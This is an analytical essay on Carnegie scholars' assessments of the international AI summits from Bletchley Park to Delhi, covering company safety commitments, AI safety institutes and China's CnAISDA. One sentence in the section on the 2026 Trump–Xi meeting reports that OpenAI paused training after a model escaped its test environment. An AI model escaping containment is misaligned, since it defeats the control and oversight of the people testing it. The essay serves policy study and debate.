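# Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program on international AI summits and institutions

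## The Carnegie program and the Bletchley Park summit of 2023

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, founded in 1910, is a think tank in Washington that studies diplomacy, security and governance. Its research centers abroad include Carnegie Europe in Brussels and Carnegie India in New Delhi. Its publications carry a notice that Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy and that the views are the authors' own (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Carnegie therefore has no institutional position on the international AI summits that began in 2023. People who worked in different parts of Carnegie have published their own assessments of the summits, and they do not always agree.

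The Technology and International Affairs Program is the part of Carnegie that has written most directly on international AI summits and institutions. Carnegie announced its first director, Katherine Charlet, in July 2017. On the Carnegie Endowment's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program* page, the program lists four fields of work: AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology and the "information environment", which covers problems such as propaganda and disinformation. The program also claims that more than a hundred years of independence protect it from capture by industry and government.

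The program's name appears on four pieces about AI summits and institutions. Hadrien Pouget wrote about France's plans for its summit in July 2024, and in August he, Claire Dennis and many co-authors wrote about scientific assessments of AI's risks. Scott Singer wrote about AI companies' safety promises in January 2025. In June 2025, Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest described China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Raluca Csernatoni, a critic of the summits, writes from Carnegie Europe. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar wrote as Carnegie's president, from 2021 to July 2026, and did not belong to the program.

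The summits came at intervals of six months to a year:

- 1–2 November 2023: the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking, with the UK as host
- May 2024: the AI Seoul Summit, with South Korea and the UK as co-hosts
- February 2025: the AI Action Summit in Paris
- February 2026: the AI Impact Summit in Delhi

The original schedule put the summits closer together. The law firm Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave November 2024 as the date of the French summit.

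"Frontier AI", the subject of the first summit, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The systems that qualify change as models improve, and in late 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 set the standard. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies or reduces the risks of AI. In some countries, the institute tests models itself.

Governments and companies can put their names to promises of very different weight. In a declaration, governments record what they jointly believe or intend. A voluntary commitment is more specific, because a company or a government undertakes a particular act, such as submitting a model for testing, but nobody can enforce it. A binding rule has the force of law. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of powerful models, and a US executive order of October 2023 required certain companies to report large training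 runs to the government. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a binding rule is not always a lasting one.)

Most arguments about the summits concern whether they produced substance or symbolism. Substance means outcomes that change conduct, such as duties, tests, funded bodies and published findings, while symbolism means statements and ceremony without such effects. Distinguishing them requires asking what the participants promised, whom the promise bound, which body continued the work after the summit, and what followed.

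### Cuéllar's verdict

A week after the first summit, on 9 November 2023, Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called its progress "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement". He granted in his opening line that the British had not come close to solving every policy problem with AI. His praise rested on four results:

- Governments and leading companies had committed themselves to safety tests of advanced models before release.
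- The UK and the United States had each announced an AI safety institute, which he expected to be the first two in a global network.
- A group of scientists under Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, would write a report on AI's capabilities and risks. Cuéllar ranked this above the institutes.
- Ministers, diplomats, executives and researchers had got to know one another, many of them meeting for the first time. He thought the resulting trust arguably as consequential as the commitments.

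His sense of urgency came from the pace of the technology. He wrote that the computing power used to train AI systems had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, and that the next models might take ten times as much as GPT-4 and arrive within a year. He cited an unnamed private-sector delegate who thought that systems built between 2025 and 2030 might show "rogue behaviors" that humans would struggle to control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarizes the first day's roundtables, was more guarded. The group on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that the evidence did not rule one out for future models. It also raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development.

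Cuéllar also credited the summit with spurring action elsewhere, citing the American executive order, a draft code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, and a new United Nations advisory panel. But the White House issued its order before the summit opened, and the G7 code came out of a separate process led by Japan. The approaching summit may well have hurried officials along, but Cuéllar offered no evidence beyond the timing.

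The institutes and the science report were the results most likely to outlast the summit, because each gave someone specific work to do. The UK government's first milestone for its institute was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

### What the delegates disagreed about

The sharpest dispute Cuéllar described was over open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. He wrote that most of the AI safety community saw serious risks in completely open models, while "a few puritans" preached open-source orthodoxy. But he acknowledged that accessible models could keep economic power from concentrating in a handful of companies.

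Support for openness looks broader in other accounts. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, defended open release at the opening session, according to Bill Drexel, a security analyst interviewed for TIME in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023). France also leaned toward openness; *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) notes that President Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018. At the roundtable on unpredictable advances, led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, participants noted that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its open release, but they also asked for a fuller discussion of the benefits.

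Delegates also disagreed about how broad the agenda should be. Some feared that catastrophic risks, which can seem abstract, would crowd out harms already visible, such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs. Others wanted to discuss whether poorer countries would share in the benefits. Cuéllar wrote that few people denied these issues mattered, but they disagreed about what to do. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives at the table, praised the testing commitments but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", as Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported.

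The hardest questions came up in a closed final session of heads of government, chief executives and a few civil society groups, including Carnegie. Participants asked at what level of capability or complexity a model becomes dangerous, and how the rest of the world should engage China. They also asked whose values an AI system should follow when cultures disagree vigorously about their ideals, and how countries can check that others are keeping their word. Cuéllar left these questions open and added some of his own, such as what "tripwires" should subject a model to closer scrutiny and how billions of automated software agents will behave when they deal with one another.

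He left out one proposal that bears directly on the worth of the summit's promises. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants argued that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory basis. Some also suggested that governments might in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. In the UK government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

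### Who agreed to test models

Cuéllar misstated who made the testing commitment. He wrote that twenty-eight governments joined the leading companies in subjecting advanced models to "a battery of safety tests before release", and that the UK had persuaded China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign. The summit produced two texts on successive days, and he treated them as one.

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed on 1 November to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI and resolved to work together to understand that risk. They affirmed that developers of frontier systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and they included evaluation metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise in their shared agenda. No government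 committed to testing models before release or to requiring companies to do so.

The testing commitment is in a separate statement of 2 November, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). Its backers were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the United States and the European Union, and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

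| | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Safety testing statement, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU |
| China, Brazil, India, Indonesia | All four | None |
| Companies | None | Ten |
| Position on testing | Developers have a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing | Governments have a role in seeing that outsiders test models before and after release |
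| Legal force | None | None |

Even the backers of the statement promised less than Cuéllar's phrase suggests. Governments recognized an "increasing role" in ensuring that external evaluations take place, each under its own laws, and planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". The UK government used firmer language in the chair's summary, writing that countries had agreed to "state-led testing" before release and that the companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. But the participants set no standard that a model had to meet and no consequence for a model that did badly.

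News reports at the time described China's position correctly. In a Reuters report of 2 November, Sandle, Coulter and colleagues wrote that China was not on the list of countries backing the testing plan and that Chinese representatives did not take part in the second day. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told reporters that he had got what he wanted, China's presence and its signature on the declaration. A day later, the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended the leaders' meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The ministry would not explain why China had declined to back the testing proposal. The reports therefore conflict on whether Wu attended, but not on whether China stayed out of the agreement. Carnegie's website still carried Cuéllar's sentence, without a correction, in late 2026.

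The mistake matters because Cuéllar, by combining the two texts, described a broad and demanding agreement that included China, which would have been a remarkable piece of diplomacy. The declaration was broad but contained few demands. The testing statement was more demanding, but it covered only a smaller group of allies and their own companies.

The UK's achievement was narrower but not trivial. The ten companies included the developers of the most capable models of the day, and their home governments backed the same statement. Chinese developers were still behind. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies China's technology, told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed Baidu's chatbot even in Chinese. The plan therefore covered most of the developers that mattered for the next generation of models, but it did nothing to bring the United States and China under common rules. Drexel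 said that anyone who saw the two countries "coming together on AI from this summit" was missing the larger picture. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative was more hopeful, and thought that later summits could become a useful forum alongside the G7 and direct talks between the two powers.

Eight months later Pouget, writing for the program, described the outcome more precisely. He reported that twenty-eight countries signed the declaration, and he named voluntary company commitments and national institutes as the most substantial results of the push on frontier risks. He also observed that France had signed international declarations about grave threats from AI while playing those threats down at home. This suggests that a government's signature was weak evidence of what it would do next.

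### Carnegie's part in the preparations

Cuéllar disclosed that Carnegie staff had worked "behind the scenes" with the UK to support parts of the summit. They had argued for an international panel of experts, helped sketch the idea of an AI institute and advised on how to make it succeed, and pressed for an international commitment to test sophisticated models before release. His own organization had therefore asked for three of the four results he praised. He also noted that the American reporting requirement for training runs matched a recommendation in a recent Carnegie piece.

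The UK government's roundtable summaries name him as chair of the session on what the international community should do about AI, a role he does not mention in the article. The session's priorities for the following year included a shared understanding of frontier capabilities and a coordinated approach to evaluating models, and a week later he praised the summit for progress on both.

The verdict still has value. He disclosed his involvement voluntarily, and his closeness to the event let him report things few others could, such as the questions from the closed session. But he was judging work he had contributed to, and his error about the testing commitment makes that work look more successful, since it turns an agreement among ten countries and the EU into the worldwide one that Carnegie had sought. Haste is enough to explain the error, since officials released the two texts a day apart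 and the British government itself presented them as parts of one success.

We cannot judge how much Carnegie's advice mattered from Cuéllar's word alone. The British documents list Carnegie as an attendee and Cuéllar as a chair, but they do not credit Carnegie with the institute, the report or the testing plan. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders before the summit, so Carnegie was one of many advisers. Cuéllar does not say which Carnegie staff gave the advice, so it would be wrong to attribute it to the program. Still, the program's claim to be free from government capture should be considered alongside this episode, in which people at Carnegie helped a government plan an event and Carnegie's president then called it a triumph.

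Cuéllar became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, in January 2026, while he was still president of Carnegie. In August, Anthropic, one of the ten companies behind the testing statement, named him its first chief global affairs officer. Both appointments came more than two years after the article, so they are no evidence of a motive in 2023, but they are relevant to what he has written about the summits since then.

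The official record independently confirms Cuéllar's account of the institutes and the science report. All the countries present, including China, welcomed Bengio's report. Cuéllar wrongly attributed such broad support to the testing plan. The new relationships are harder to check, but the participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes both China and Carnegie, which is modest evidence that the relationships lasted at least six months.

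## Company promises in Seoul and the change of agenda in Paris and Delhi

Ten companies had backed a general plan for safety testing at Bletchley Park. Six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the hosts secured more specific promises from sixteen companies, which signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), known as the Seoul Commitments. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

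Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, meaning its own written plan for handling severe risks, before the summit in France. The plan had to cover four steps:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, explain how the company chose them, and give examples.
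3. Describe how the company will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behavior or by protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model crosses a threshold. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies also promised to assign staff and money to the work, report on it publicly, and explain outsiders' role in judging the risks.

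The thresholds, often called red lines, are the core of the text, and each company sets its own. Governments may offer input "as appropriate", but no outside body decides whether a threshold is sensible or whether a model has crossed it. A company may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why. Still, the Seoul Commitments are easier to check than anything companies signed at Bletchley Park, because each company promised to produce a document by a deadline.

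### Singer's hope for the Chinese companies

Two weeks before the Paris summit, the program published *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer 2025), which argued that the largest gap in the Seoul list, the absence of most Chinese companies, was closing. The organizers had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, but only Zhipu had signed. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Sixteen of them had not signed in Seoul.

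Singer thought the Seoul Commitments had directly inspired the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, because he found the two texts very similar and sometimes identical in wording. Under both, companies commit to attack their own models to find dangerous flaws (red-teaming), disclose what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal structures for safety. The Chinese commitments also call for public research into "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents.

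Singer gave two reasons for taking the Chinese promises seriously. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced them, and an industry consortium guided by the ministry led the effort, so the companies had reason to think the government was watching. The same consortium had drawn up recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer saw the promises as part of a wider pattern, in which China tends to launch a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international one. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration.

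He also acknowledged that the Chinese companies promised more on data security and open-source models but did not commit to red lines. Singer suggested that the Chinese government wanted growth and, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, did not want to seem to be overregulating again.

This difference matters more than Singer's headline implies. The convergence he found was real, but it was in the less demanding part of the Seoul Commitments. A company can red-team a model, publish the results and release the model anyway. Only the second and fourth steps could require it to hold a model back, and those steps have no Chinese equivalent.

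Singer wanted more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul Commitments in Paris and then publish frameworks, as Western companies were doing. He wrote that, with the US and Chinese governments making little progress, companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent. He stated that voluntary promises set a minimum standard and do not replace regulation.

### Csernatoni's objection

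Csernatoni (2024) was far less patient with the summits in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, written for Carnegie Europe in October 2024. She called them "pageantry" and said these high-profile gatherings often end in symbolic declarations and voluntary promises. Neither Bletchley Park nor Seoul had produced a binding agreement to pause high-risk development. She allowed that voluntary commitments help in the early stages of regulating a technology, but argued that without enforcement, companies pick the guidelines that suit them and the drive for technological superiority pushes ethical concerns aside.

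Csernatoni wanted summits to become "launchpads for binding international agreements" and other institutions to keep to what they do best. The Council of Europe, for example, would work on human rights, and the UN on unequal access to AI.

Her own best example, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, shows how difficult this is. She praised it as the first legally binding treaty of its kind, but observed that it has no robust mechanism for reporting or enforcement and may not cover national security. She also offered no way of bringing the United States and China into a binding agreement, which was the difficulty Singer had started from.

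Singer and Csernatoni disagree less than the words "scaffolding" and "pageantry" suggest, since neither thinks promises are enough. Singer expected promises to make it easier to pass laws, while Csernatoni feared they would replace laws. Which of them was right is partly a factual question, and there is now nearly two years of evidence on it.

### What the companies did

Singer got part of what he wanted within ten days. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February 2025 that the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had joined the Seoul Commitments, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. But Alibaba and DeepSeek, the company in Singer's headline, had still not joined in mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has seven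 experts grade nine developers.

Publication of the frameworks went less well. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. The December 2025 edition still counted twelve, ten from the original sixteen signatories and two, Nvidia's and Magic's, from the four that joined later.

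METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names the companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. All three Chinese signatories had therefore missed the deadline, the Paris summit, by months. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reached the same conclusion about them in 2025, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. Zhipu and the French company Mistral still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

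The published frameworks also vary in content. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Only seven of the twenty signatories had both. The Seoul Commitments allow other kinds of thresholds, such as estimates of risk, so a framework without capability thresholds does not necessarily break the promise.

The Future of Life Institute reported that even some of the seven (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul Commitments permit changes that a company explains, so this may not count as a breach, which is itself a good argument for Csernatoni's side. The institute's grades are opinions, but they give little sign that signing made a difference outside the leading group. For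 safety frameworks, the signatories Zhipu and Mistral got a D− and an F, the same grades as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed.

The law has developed in Singer's favor. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, including how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. This is close to a legally binding version of the Seoul promise. Voluntary frameworks evidently did not prevent legislation, and they gave legislators a working model, although the resemblance alone does not prove that they copied it. However, the permanent structure is in an American state, not between the United States and China, where Singer most wanted it.

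In July 2025, research institutes presented the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* at a conference in Shanghai. It extended the December text to international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, and the organizers said they would follow up with disclosures and tests. Naming frontier risks narrows the gap that Singer identified, but the gap will remain until companies say what they would refuse to release.

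### Ceremony between Washington and Beijing

By 2026 Singer was asking governments to act themselves. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published as the two presidents were about to meet in Beijing, Singer (2026) accepted that earlier dialogues had failed but thought this one could be different. In July, Sheehan (2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel", which he called modest and pragmatic, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for Carnegie's Asia Program.

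Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington that September. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026), of Carnegie's American Statecraft Program, accused both presidents and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action". Days before the meeting, Trump had told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Technology executives then attended a White House state dinner with Xi, in the same week that OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after one escaped its test environment. Prescott wrote that a new hotline might amount to little more than an arrangement for the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier to answer their phones.

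Csernatoni had made a similar criticism of summits with dozens of countries. Prescott's case suggests that a summit between only two countries can still be ceremonial, at least when one of the leaders does not want an agreement. But he was slightly too harsh when he wrote that the meeting yielded no further details on the AI dialogue that Trump's team had announced beforehand. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had set up a channel on AI's risks and benefits and scheduled another exchange for November. This is a small result, but governments have to talk before they can reach an understanding.

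### Pouget's advice to France

The Seoul summit had already dropped "safety" from its name and added innovation and inclusion to its agenda, and France planned to go further. In July 2024 Pouget described a French vision of openness and innovation that was at least partly a reaction to the "securitization" of AI by the United States and the UK, which treated it as a security matter.

The French suspected that talk of catastrophic risk protects the leading AI companies, most of them American, because demanding safety rules would shut out companies that couldn't meet them. Pouget traced this view to a report by a government-appointed commission led by the person organizing the summit. The commission largely dismissed frontier risks as hype. It objected in particular to an American rule requiring providers of computing power to report foreign customers who trained powerful models, which it saw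 as a way to slow and spy on foreign competitors. Pouget pointed out that the United States had imposed reporting requirements on its own companies too.

He thought France was well placed to lead on openness because it had a credible AI industry, seats in all the relevant international bodies, and better relations with China and India than the United States or the EU had. Many countries were more worried about missing the benefits of AI than about its dangers. But he thought France would have to convince other governments that its concern for openness was genuine, because openness also suited the French company Mistral, and France had nearly caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its rules on powerful models.

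Pouget mainly advised France to offer its own account of AI's risks instead of merely denying the British and American one. France could stress concentrated power, job disruption, and the loss of languages and cultures, and show that open development addresses these better than security rules. He warned that trying to go back on earlier agreements would antagonize allies.

The Seoul record gives only limited support to the French suspicion that safety rules favor large companies. The biggest American developers have published the most detailed frameworks, which fits that suspicion, but Cohere and Magic, which are much smaller, have published frameworks too. Writing a framework is evidently not much of a barrier to entry, though rules that are more expensive to follow might be.

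### The Paris result

The Paris summit in February 2025 changed the sides that Pouget had described. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) report in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie India essay collection, that the closing statement dealt with sustainability, human rights and inclusion, and moved away from the existential threats prominent at the two earlier summits. To that extent, France followed Pouget's recommendation to replace British and American concerns with broader ones. The United States and the UK declined to sign.

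The British government said the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not do enough about AI and national security. Pouget had anticipated this kind of objection from an ally that still thought of AI as a security problem. The United States objected for the opposite reason. Vice President J. D. Vance used his speech to turn attention from safety to opportunity, and warned that excessive European regulation would hold back innovation.

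Writing in July 2024, Pouget assumed that France would argue for innovation against a US government focused on security. Seven months later, the US government was arguing for innovation more bluntly than France and criticizing Europe for rules that France had tried to soften. The change followed the US election in November. Pouget could hardly have known the result, but still treated the American position as fixed. Csernatoni, writing in October, at least warned that the election might sharply change the direction of countries that had signed the Council of Europe's convention.

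After the Paris summit, Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) for the program. The paper covers CnAISDA, the Chinese network launched during the summit, rather than the quarrel over the summit's statement.

### Delhi and the defense of photo opportunities

The change of agenda is visible in the declarations themselves. Singh and colleagues counted how often each one refers to AI safety:

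| Summit | References to AI safety | Countries endorsing | US and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28, and the EU | Both signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10, and the EU | Both signed |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 57 or 58, and the EU | Neither signed |
| Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 92, and the EU | Both signed |

(The essays give both figures for Paris, and for Seoul they count nine countries but name ten.)

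Counting words is a crude measure, since the Bletchley Declaration refers to safety fifteen times but obliged nobody to do anything about it. Still, the wording in Delhi was deliberate. The Delhi declaration refers to "secure and trusted AI" and links public trust to benefits in healthcare, farming and education. China and Russia also signed it. In one of the essays, Tejas Bharadwaj credits India with balancing the world's divergent approaches to AI. His own evidence supports a less flattering explanation. The United States used its statement at the summit to reject any mechanism for governing AI globally, and it could sign the declaration because the text contained no such mechanism.

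Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, also promised to publish anonymized findings on how people use their systems and to test models better in underrepresented languages and cultures. Usage data would help governments trying to understand AI's effect on jobs, and a model that nobody has properly tested in Tamil or Swahili may well be unsafe in that language. But neither promise concerns red lines or could lead a company to withhold a model.

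The declaration did not cover much of what happened at the Delhi summit. The summit drew about 600,000 people and more than $200 billion in announced investments. One working group proposed a shared repository of safety tests for poorer countries, so safety had not disappeared from the agenda altogether. Another created the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that have worked in practice and that other countries can copy. Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh warn in their essay that the Commons could become an unreliable archive without steady funding, and suggest adding projects that failed. They also disclose that Carnegie India contributed to the Commons, so they too were assessing their own organization's work.

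Cuéllar, who attended all four summits, assessed them two months after Delhi in a Carnegie India podcast, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar 2026). (The transcript is machine-made and may contain errors.) He thought the Seoul Commitments had mattered and were a good start, but were too general. A promise to test leaves open which tests to run, how far outsiders take part, and who hears about the results. He called the turn in Paris "predictable and reasonable". He also defended Delhi's attention to crops and public services, arguing that countries will not seriously discuss a technology's risks unless they also discuss what they stand to gain from it.

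Singh asked Cuéllar about the criticism that summits are photo opportunities for politicians and executives. Cuéllar largely accepted the description but denied that it was damning. He said that the eradication of smallpox, the cut in nuclear weapons from about 70,000 to 12,000, and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals had all taken "a lot of symbolism" and many meetings at which people wondered whether they had accomplished anything.

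His examples are historically fair, but they support Csernatoni's argument at least as well. The Montreal Protocol is a binding treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union made many of their nuclear cuts under treaties with inspections. The dull meetings were worthwhile because some of them led to obligations. Four AI summits have produced no obligations between countries, and their declarations moved further, from Bletchley Park to Delhi, from the subject on which obligations seemed most urgent in 2023.

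The achievements Cuéllar listed were mostly institutional: the safety institutes, a UN scientific panel, and transparency laws in California and New York. He also said that frontier companies were taking their plans for managing risk very seriously. Three months later, the Future of Life Institute described the leading companies as backing away from pledges to pause. When Cuéllar made his remarks, he was already a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, and Singh did not mention this in the introduction.

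He acknowledged that the world still lacked, among other things, any certainty that all models capable of helping people build biological or cyber weapons are tested before release. In November 2023 he had written that twenty-eight governments had signed up to such tests.

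## AI safety institutes and China's counterpart

Governments that want to test AI models themselves have mostly given the job to AI safety institutes. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link their institutes. The same ten countries had backed the safety testing statement at Bletchley Park. China joined neither statement. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but are not members, while Kenya joined without having signed.

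After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its membership was the same in July 2026. The UK took over as coordinator; the United States had been the first chair. In San Francisco, the members had written about helping governments understand AI's risks "in order to minimize harm". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced the new name, put more weight on public trust, jobs and the adoption of AI.

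The network's work has become more technical too. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists some principles that members had agreed on by February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, publish enough for others to repeat it, and estimate their uncertainty. In July the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out everything a model can do. This is useful because two institutes that test the same model in different ways may reach different conclusions about its dangers. But the guidance does not oblige a company to submit a model or a government to act on a bad result.

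The two oldest institutes, in the UK and the United States, have both been renamed. The UK's became the AI Security Institute about a year after it was founded, and in June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their testing seems to have continued. That month, Singer and colleagues described both institutes as testing models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, and thought the American center had kept many of its core functions. But its founding director had resigned soon after President Trump took office. The United States had also promised $11 million to the international network of AI safety institutes, including $3.8 million through an aid agency that the new administration had largely dismantled.

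### National designs

The institutes never had a common design. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, June 2024) compared them for Carnegie India. The United States had put its institute inside its standards agency, and Singapore had given the role to an existing university research center. The EU's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act. The British institute had already tested five models but had no regulatory powers. Mohanty and Bharadwaj thought one measure of the network's success would be whether such different bodies could use each other's methods, and the 2026 guidance is a step in that direction.

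They also wanted India to set up an institute, partly because national expertise in testing could "help counteract burdensome regulation". India announced one in January 2025 and, like Canada and France, divided the work among several existing organizations. But Singer and colleagues noticed that when France and India announced their institutes, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. By the Paris summit, ten jurisdictions had institutes, but the concern about control that had led to the earliest ones was fading.

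### What CnAISDA is

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, went against this trend. It debuted at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025, and its founding document called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

The program's paper on CnAISDA appeared four months later. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. Singer also convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* page. That experience helps him study a body about which little is public, but it may also incline him to value the contact that CnAISDA offers.

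They found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions of AI, including with other institutes. It did not test models. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's equivalent of the other institutes, but the resemblance was slight. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than a hundred full-time staff. CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name.

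CnAISDA is a coalition, and some of its members do test models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry have tested for output that the government considers harmful to China's image and for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model would advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues warned that the quality of this work was sometimes unclear. The China Center for Information Industry Development is an odd member because it has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggested that it might provide administrative support, or speak for industrial development in a coalition with many safety specialists.

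Structuring CnAISDA as a coalition spared the government from choosing between rival institutions but left the body's official standing vague. Singer and colleagues guessed that its backer might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In October 2025, the same three researchers reported in AI Frontiers that an official from the commission had since publicly confirmed that CnAISDA had government backing.

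CnAISDA's strength is its people, many of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing:

- Fu Ying announced CnAISDA in Paris and defended it in the *South China Morning Post*, where she also argued, against Yoshua Bengio, that flaws are easier to find in open-source models.
- Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award. In 2024 he told a conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful "new species" and that, if they did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".
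- Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired an advisory body whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to remain always under human control.

### From Bletchley Park to Beijing

Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s. The idea of an institute came later and from abroad:

- **2023:** Prominent Chinese researchers signed two international statements on extreme risks from AI. In November, Chinese delegates were at Bletchley Park when the UK and the United States announced their institutes.
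- **June 2024:** At a conference in Beijing, the American physicist Max Tegmark's comments prompted several Chinese panelists to speak enthusiastically about a Chinese institute.
- **July 2024:** The Communist Party's leadership set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it meant.
- **Later in 2024:** Groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete for the role, and some put up websites claiming to represent China's institute. In September, Yi Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations about a national network.
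- **February 2025:** CnAISDA appeared in Paris, with a distributed structure like those France and India had announced a month earlier.

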